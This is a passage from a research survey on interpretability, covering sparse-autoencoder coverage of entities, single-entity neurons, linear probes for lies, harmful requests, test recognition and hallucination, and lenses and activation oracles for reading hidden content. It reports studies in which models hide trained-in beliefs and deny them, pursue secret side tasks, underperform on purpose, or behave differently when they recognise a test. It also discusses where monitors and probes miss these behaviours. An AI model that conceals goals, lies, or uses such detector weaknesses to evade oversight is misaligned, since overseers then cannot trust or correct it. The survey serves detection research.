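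*Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60 percent of London's 32 boroughs in its largest SAE, although Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Coverage can therefore be incomplete even when there are few alternatives.

Templeton and colleagues then compared coverage with word frequency for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" features, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million alive features, because 65 percent of its features never activated in the sample. (Some of these may respond to concepts too rare to appear in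 it.)

By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Each feature needs one vector to detect the concept and another to rebuild the activation. If the model's activations had 4,096 numbers, as GPT-J's do, the SAE would have about 8 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-J.

The threshold frequency was similar in all four categories, although there are only 118 elements and many thousands of cities. This is fairly good evidence that a concept's own frequency matters more than the size of its category. But the test covered only concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and the frequency counts came from a simple text search, which doesn't distinguish the metal "lead" from the verb.

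The test also couldn't separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from that of Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that the SAE's data matters even when the model stays the same. It compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs, all for Gemma-2-9b. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs left more linear structure unexplained, which extra features could in principle have captured. The comparison didn't count entities, but it suggests that training an SAE on business news might reveal more features for companies.

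### How much a dictionary of a given size covers

Suppose a model knows $M$ = 10 million people, places and products, and the $i$-th most frequently mentioned one receives a share of mentions proportional to $i^{-s}$. If an SAE has features for the $N$ most frequent entities, it covers a share $N/M$ of all entities and a share

$$C(N) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} i^{-s}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} i^{-s}}$$

of all mentions. For $s = 1$, a pattern known as Zipf's law, this is about $(\ln N + 0.58)/(\ln M + 0.58)$.

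| Features for entities | Share of entities | Mentions, $s = 0.74$ | Mentions, $s = 1$ | Mentions, $s = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 8% | 45% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 59% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 29% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 54% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Under Zipf's law, a million features cover 86 percent of mentions but leave out nine entities in ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of features adds about 14 percentage points of mentions. An SAE with 12 million alive features would have a million entity features if one in twelve stood for an entity, but that proportion is a guess.

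The results depend heavily on the exponent. Michaud and colleagues used 1.5 in a simulation. They also ranked the features of one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, by how often each was active. The frequencies fell with an exponent of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for a larger SAE. These exponents describe features of every kind, not just those for entities, and may differ from the exponents of the underlying concepts.

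Which share matters depends on the use. Someone who uses an SAE to analyze ordinary text will mostly encounter covered entities, but uncovered ones will come up much more often in a list of companies, as in the CEO dataset, because every company has equal weight.

### What larger dictionaries add

The calculation assumes that every extra feature goes to a new entity, but some go to entities that already have one. In the SAEs for Sonnet, one San Francisco feature at the smallest size became two at the middle size and eleven at the largest, each more specific. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that after a doubling of dictionary size, only a third of the features in the larger SAE represented new concepts. If this happened at every doubling, an SAE would end up with about two distinct concepts for every three features.

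Specific features can also make general ones incomplete. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names. Once another feature responds to "Lily", activating only that one incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both, so the general feature comes to respond to female names except Lily. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who relied on the general feature to find every female name in a text would miss Lily without warning.

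The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for every design. The wider dictionaries also made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size.

A newer study found more encouraging results from scaling. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, and frequent features were more likely to persist. The largest SAEs kept broad features while adding narrow ones, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 features were best at recovering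 the categories in a hierarchy of places.

In some cases a broad feature got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at larger sizes. This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest ones. Some splitting may therefore result from too strict a limit on active features rather than from dictionary size. It is unclear how far this applies to the internal activations of models that write text.

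Peng and colleagues also prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the most frequent features. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.5, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as the cube root of dictionary size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary eight times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the guaranteed number.

A more extreme possibility is that a few common concepts use up most of the dictionary. Some concepts vary continuously, like the hours on a clock, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding features for ever smaller parts of the range. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one such concept took so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also varied the concept's strength, which they consider more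 realistic, the SAE stopped benefiting from more features after about two per dimension. If concepts in real networks vary like that, they may not use up the dictionary.

Even a large dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained, and the usual score can hide how much. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a few huge values can put nearly all of an activation's variance along one direction, which an SAE reproduces almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

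$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}.$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, they missed 12 to 33 percent of that remaining variance. The SAEs had only four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so larger ones might do better.

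None of these percentages measures how many entities lack a feature. An entity without one adds to the error only when a text mentions it, so an SAE could lack features for millions of obscure people and still have a good score.

### Neurons that respond to one entity

Searching a model's own neurons for entities doesn't require training a dictionary. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* used 200 well-known entities to search the MLP layers of seven language models for neurons resembling the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

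For each entity, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation by its usual mean and spread on 399 generic prompts, giving a value $z$, and ranked neurons by

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(z)^2}{\mathrm{std}(z)}.$$

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to an entity's name and about equally whatever the prompt asks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of the entities. But the researchers used only two prompts per entity, and among half a million neurons, some will respond nearly equally to two prompts by chance. Experiments that change the neurons' activity give more convincing evidence.

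Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Reversing the activation of an entity's top neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

The researchers also tried the opposite, replacing the entity's name in a question with "X", setting the activation at "X" to an average over entities, and switching on the entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, this put the first token of a correct answer among the top five predictions 63.3 percent of the time. Switching on another entity's neuron and using the average alone each worked 1.8 percent of the time. The 63.3 percent is probably somewhat high, because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best.

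By a stricter criterion, activating a single neuron worked for 74 of the 131 entities, or 37 percent of the original 200. Activating the top five neurons worked for one more entity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, activating five neurons worked for only 5 of the 200 entities, so neurons with this much control may be uncommon outside the Qwen family.

The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was also the top neuron for most misspellings and variants of the name. A single neuron ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that these neurons respond to an entity rather than a particular spelling, although the tests covered only three entities.

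Some neurons in the full list seem less specific. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to the last word.

The study describes the effects as clearest for popular entities, but all 200 entities were selected for their popularity, so the results don't show how quickly the effects weaken for obscure ones. Even if each of the about 114,000 neurons in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B served a different entity, they would cover only about 1 percent of the 10 million entities in the example above.

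### Three reasons an entity may be missing

If an entity has no feature because it's rare, adding features to the SAE or training it on more text about that entity should eventually produce one. The frequency thresholds for Sonnet's SAEs suggest that rarity is a common cause of missing features. Linear relations are also linked to training frequency, but for features, the SAE's training text may matter as well as the model's.

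Having many alternatives probably reduces coverage mainly by making each one rarer. If the number of companies grows tenfold while the total number of mentions stays the same, the average company appears a tenth as often. Comparing equally frequent entities from small and large categories would isolate the effect of category size, and the four categories tested on Sonnet come close to this.

Crowding might still matter by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an artificial test in which researchers packed 3,200 equally frequent directions into 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. Two common SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Neither rarity nor a shortage of features can explain this. A third design recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so crowding didn't make them impossible to find.

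Third, the model may represent an entity by combining attributes. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Three attributes with 100 possible values each need 300 features but can distinguish up to a million entities. The model would then contain the information without having a feature for each entity, as with the superposed attributes in the storage constructions.

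One test is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ask the model about the entity. If the model still answers correctly, a combination of existing features probably carries the information. If it answers correctly only with the original activation, the information is in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Running this test on the missing London boroughs would show whether combinations of features already represented them or whether they needed a larger dictionary.

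A dedicated feature doesn't prove the model treats the entity as a unit either. Peng and colleagues found that small dictionaries can merge several concepts into one feature, such as one that responds both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers films. A small SAE could similarly merge attributes that usually occur together into a feature that looks specific to one person. Entity neurons are better evidence of this because they are part of the model itself, and changing one can remove or restore facts about a particular entity.

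## Safety behaviours that come down to a few outcomes

A lie detector only has to separate a model's lies from its honest statements. It doesn't need to identify the person or company a lie is about, which may be one that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no feature for. Several other safety questions also have just two answers, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it.

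The text itself can still be about anything. One lie might be a false report about a software test, and another might be the denial of a hidden goal. In the terms used for relations, a lie detector has an enormous domain and a range of two, so researchers can collect thousands of examples of each answer, which they can't do for CEOs. With enough examples of both classes, a linear probe can learn

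$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the interval from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability of a lie. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, training has to set only 4,097, however varied the lies are.

The probe may fail on new text even though it has only two possible outputs. It is too small to store a separate answer for every possible prompt, so to detect lies about both software and goals, it has to find something in the activations that the two kinds of lie share. The most informative experiments therefore train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another.

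### Detecting lies

Several later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Goldowsky-Dill's team presented a simple factual statement as the model's own reply, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe couldn't simply rely on whether the finished statement was true.

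This probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

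A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of Gemini working as an agent. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it allowed them on 1 percent. The probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the text of Gemini's runs. It was therefore detecting signs of deception in the text, and the result doesn't show whether Gemini's own activations would reveal more.

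Natarajan and colleagues tested the original design on ten other datasets, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to deny facts they know, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Two classes are therefore easy to separate when the training examples resemble the test examples, and most of the difficulty comes from the variety of situations in which a model can deceive.

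Lies that come from training seem harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One model, which had learned that its user was female, used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French but said it had no information about the user's gender. On ordinary prompted lies, three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

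Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied data. They assembled about 163,000 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a statement the model should know is false. To use a probe as a monitor, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

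They tested this on agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside their official one. In one set of environments the best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model monitoring the agents' actions. With false alarms on 1 percent of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a separate monitoring model did. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

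The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the monitoring models couldn't read the agents' reasoning, where a secret plan may be obvious. The researchers set the alarm thresholds for both the probes and the monitoring models on the same steps they used for testing, so both could have higher false-alarm rates on new steps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the designs from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperforms at maths. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold and the researchers kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No",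 did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google already uses probes to look for harmful requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them and concentrates on requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work because both use the same vocabulary. The table compares a simple linear probe, the researchers' preferred probe and a language model prompted to classify requests.

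| Test data | Error | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
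| Harmful conversations over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known methods of evading safeguards | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by another model | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses nearly every harmful request in a very long prompt because it averages its scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

If 100 tokens of harmful text appear among 900,000 tokens of code, they contribute one part in 9,000 to the average. The preferred probe calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. It works on very long prompts even though the researchers trained it only on shorter ones. Another design, which takes the highest single-token score, missed only 0.4 percent of these requests but falsely flagged 7.8 percent of long harmless prompts.

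Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A probe that catches 90 percent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 10,000 harmless requests along with the 90 harmful ones. Companies can reduce this problem by using the probe as a first check that takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the 8 percent of cases the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, although the uncertainty is large.

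*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of a similar arrangement on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. That 0.05 percent includes any false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher. The probe alone selected about 110 times as many exchanges as the whole system flagged, so its usefulness depends on the second classifier. In about 198,000 attempts to get around the system, testers found one serious weakness. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show how well it detects other kinds of harm.

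### Recognising a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, the test misrepresents how the model will behave in use. To look for this recognition, researchers compare activations on test prompts with activations on ordinary ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averages the activations for each group and uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction.

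*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a probe to six open models to distinguish real conversations from test questions taken from three benchmarks. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC is above 0.7 in every model. The models rarely mention being tested. A language model judge found no sign of this in at least 93.9 percent of responses. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes such statements more common, so the direction affects what the models write. In the one model family for which the researchers compared training stages, the two kinds of prompt were already separable before the model learned to act as an assistant.

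This evidence is weaker than it sounds because benchmark questions look different from everyday conversations, and a model can represent "this is a maths problem" without representing "someone is testing me". Distinguishing the two kinds of prompt would help even a model that has only learned to predict text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* guards against some surface cues by comparing its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only the prompt's length or special tokens. These checks don't rule out that the probes detect subtler differences in topic or style.

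*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) picks the threshold with the largest gap between the share of tests it catches and its false-alarm rate. By that rule, catching 80 percent of tests with a 20 percent false-alarm rate is as good as catching 62 percent with a 2 percent rate. This may be acceptable for comparing models, but a detector that flags a fifth of ordinary conversations would be of little use in deployment.

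### Refusing or inventing an answer

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the best-known simple mechanism for a safety behaviour in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful ones. This gave researchers a way to control refusal, but it didn't explain how a model judges that a request is harmful.

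Models should also decline to answer when they lack the information. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests whether this depends on how well a linear map fits the relation being asked about. Its hypothesis is that a map that works for a whole relation will also give a plausible answer for a subject that doesn't exist, making it harder for the model to detect that it has no information about that subject.

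The researchers took 15 relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and invented 200 subjects for each, such as a landmark called Tedoso Hall and a company called Dalete Systems. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five of the 3,000. They questioned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Since the subjects were made up, the researchers counted any specific answer as a hallucination, even one that the model hedged. Another language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 examples they checked.

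Hallucination rates averaged 21 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral, 64 percent for Gemma and 87 percent for Qwen. Each model hallucinated more often on relations that are easier to read, meaning those that a linear map fits better, as measured by the directional similarity score on real facts. The correlations between this score and the hallucination rate were 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral, and they stayed positive when the researchers left out any one relation.

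The number of possible answers might explain this without any role for linear maps. A model can reasonably guess "United States" for the country of an unknown landmark, but it has no similarly safe guess for the CEO of an unknown company. The researchers therefore measured the number and concentration of the answers in the original dataset and added these measures to a regression over all 60 combinations of model and relation. The table gives the share of variation in hallucination rates that each regression explains, adjusted for the number of predictors. Every regression allows for differences between models.

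| Measure of the answers | Explained without linearity | Explained with linearity | $p$-value for linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 51.6% | 64.6% | 0.00001 |
| Evenness of the answers (normalised entropy) | 51.6% | 64.6% | 0.000001 |
| Distinct answers (logarithm) | 58.3% | 64.6% | 0.022 |
| Effective number of answers (logarithm) | 61.4% | 64.6% | 0.088 |

Linearity adds a lot to the two measures of concentration, but only about three percentage points to the effective number of answers, which isn't statistically significant. The $p$-values may also be too low, because they treat the 60 combinations as independent when each relation appears four times. The study therefore shows that linearity and hallucination are associated, but it can't separate linearity from range size. Including both measures of concentration in the regression doesn't help, because neither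 directly measures the number of answers.

How often the models hallucinate also depends heavily on the instructions. The main experiment asked for a single short phrase. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" unless they knew the answer, the hallucination rate fell to 4 percent for Mistral and to almost zero for the others. The tendency to invent answers for linear relations may therefore be easy to suppress, at least for subjects that are completely made up.

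About 81 percent of the study's 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects were at least of the right kind, such as a real country in response to a question about a country. This was more common for relations with a good linear fit, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For relations with a poor fit, models more often made up a person. When the models did answer, they were also more accurate on relations with a better fit. But a good fit doesn't show that a particular answer is safe to trust, because a linear map could correctly predict that a model will say "United States" when asked about a landmark that doesn't exist.

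### When one label covers different things

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a label such as "deceptive" can cover behaviours that have little in common inside the model. They contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. A probe could detect this kind of reflex but miss planned lies.

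Some apparent lies may not be lies. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini wrote stage directions between its false statements, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they think the prompt changed its belief about its own identity. If they are right, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, but it would be labelled a lie in a dataset.

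Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and concluded that role-play and changed beliefs still cause trouble. In *Telling FIBS*, for example, one model secretly steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials with 2 percent false alarms. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same kind of denial. The model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free customers, or the probe may be missing a lie, and nobody has an independent way to check.

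Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes for different types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. For each dataset, the best of these probes beat the general probe, and the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. This overstates what a user could achieve, since the researchers picked the best probe after seeing the results. On artificial examples where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases. The 16 probes fell into four groups with similar scores, so the model may represent far fewer types of deception than people have named.

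A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception. The general probe flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, as well as a truthful answer about known software problems from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The strongest evidence that a probe isn't relying on such cues comes from a test in which two models gave the same denial of the same goal, which was false for one and true for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the text couldn't be used to tell the lies from the true denials, yet a probe from *Telling FIBS* caught 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false alarms. The two models were trained differently, so the probe might still have detected some other effect of that training.

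How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using it as one auditing tool among several and using it to claim with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal. An imperfect cue can be enough for the first use if it helps investigators find conversations worth reading. Ruling out a hidden goal with high confidence requires evidence that the detector works on the kind of lie that matters, and researchers don't yet have examples of highly capable models that lie to protect their own goals.

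Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the model is a huge table of replies, some of them lies, stored at arbitrary addresses. No probe could tell a new lie from an honest reply, even though there are only two labels, because nothing inside the table distinguishes them. Real language models are not built this way, but the example shows why a probe depends on lies sharing some internal trace.

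### From a flag to an explanation

Even an accurate lie detector supplies little information. If half of the replies are lies, a probe that catches 94 percent of them with 3 percent false alarms gives about 0.74 bits per reply. This is more than four times what the linear map for CEOs conveyed about a company, but identifying one of 287 CEOs takes 8.2 bits. In *Telling FIBS*, the label means that the model believes at least one statement in its reply is false. It doesn't show which statement or why the model made it. When the probe monitors an agent step by step, it can show roughly when the trouble began, so an investigator knows where to start reading.

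Detecting a problem doesn't necessarily give researchers a way to fix it either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could predict factual errors before a model wrote its answer, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output predicted errors about as well as the probes did, or better. For refusal, by contrast, changing one direction does change the behaviour.

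An investigator could look for a model's hidden goal by asking about one candidate at a time and checking each denial with a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their tests in a similar way, except that they already knew which goal was real. With 1,000 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the probe would flag about 20 goals that the model doesn't have, and possibly the real one. The number of false leads grows with the number of candidates, and this method can't find a goal that isn't on the list, so recovering concealed content needs tools that don't start from a list.

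## Hidden content and long outputs

A model's secret word could be any word in the dictionary, and a hidden goal could be almost anything. The plan behind a long answer and the flaw in code are just as open-ended. Auditors can't train a classifier with one class for every possibility, so they use open-vocabulary readouts, which describe an internal state in words that nobody chose beforehand. These tools differ in how much an auditor has to know before using them and in how easily anyone can check the result.

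### Three lenses with the same decoder

The simplest readouts all use the model's own decoding step $D$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They differ in what they do to an intermediate activation $h$ before decoding it:

$$\text{logit lens: } D(h), \qquad \text{attribute lens: } D(\beta W h + b), \qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } D(J_\ell h).$$

The logit lens leaves the activation as it is. This works fairly well in late layers, where the residual stream already resembles the final state, but it often produces meaningless fragments in earlier layers.

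Hernandez and colleagues built the attribute lens from their linear relational embeddings (LREs). An auditor picks one relation, such as "capital of", and applies its LRE to the activation at a subject's name. To test whether the lens could reveal a fact that the model encoded but didn't output, they got GPT-J to repeat falsehoods. Some prompts stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the same sentence again. Others stated it once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". Without the false statements, GPT-J would have answered correctly.

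| Bait (11,891 prompts each) | Right answer first in output | In output's top three | First in attribute lens | In lens's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 41% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 25% | 63% | 78% |

The correct answer was therefore often still readable at the subject's name when the model was about to write something else. For 25 to 41 percent of the prompts, the correct answer was visible even without a lens, because it was among the model's own top three predictions.

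The answers in this test came from the whole vocabulary, but the question was fixed, so an auditor has to suspect that the model is hiding something about capitals before choosing the lens for capitals. The method also fails where LREs fail. The LRE for company CEOs matches GPT-J only 6 percent of the time, so an attribute lens for CEOs would mostly show wrong names.

### A lens without a question

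The Jacobian lens doesn't need a relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$ in that layer, and $z_s$ is the final state at position $s$, where $s \ge t$. The derivative measures how a small change to $h_t$ would change $z_s$. For a single prompt, it mixes the activation's usual effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over a thousand texts of 128 tokens keeps mainly the usual effect. The lens then lists the tokens that the activation would, on average, make more likely at the current position or later.

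The tuned lens also uses one linear map per layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's output, which makes it skip the intermediate steps. On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably on all six sets, though its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

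The list contains only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at the end of each passage. They then corrected for what all the passages have in common, which gave one direction per word, however many tokens the word has. The Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens.

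The template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also requires a list of words. A list of 12,700 is long enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't contain most people's full names.

### Countries appear, fathers don't

Rohweder and colleagues show how uneven a readout can be when no question is asked. For nine of their 14 relations, the table compares how often the correct answer appeared in OLMo-3-7B's free writing about a subject with how often it appeared among their entity lens's top five tokens.

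| Answer sought | Subjects | Appears in free writing | In the lens's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 24 | 96% | 71% |
| Athlete's sport | 318 | 69% | 36% |
| Landmark's country | 836 | 56% | 30% |
| Star's constellation | 361 | 48% | 6% |
| Person's university | 91 | 32% | 0% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 29% | 42% |
| Company's headquarters | 674 | 23% | 2% |
| Country's currency | 30 | 20% | 3% |
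| Person's father | 942 | 11% | 1% |

The two percentages have a rank correlation of 0.57 across all 14 relations. With so few relations, the estimate is imprecise, and it can't show whether fathers are missing because there are so many possible names or because few people are known for their fathers.

Some misses have other causes. The table counts correct answers for everyone in the sample, including people whose fathers' names OLMo may not have learned. Uninformative first tokens such as "University" and confusion between entities with similar names also lower the scores.

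An auditor therefore learns little when the entity lens doesn't show a fact. The lens would miss nearly every father even if the model could name him when asked. It could likewise miss a hidden fact that isn't among the first things the model associates with a subject.

### Training a model to describe activations

A newer approach puts activations into a language model and asks about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to do this. The prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. After an early layer, they add a saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

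$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The oracle then answers like any other language model. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions that the original model received, such as whether to sound formal. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. These prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can produce as many as they want.

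Karvonen and colleagues train the oracle only on activations from the original model, then use it on versions fine-tuned to hide something, so its training data includes none of the secrets it has to find.

This method still needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement with two models. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Joint training minimises

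$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

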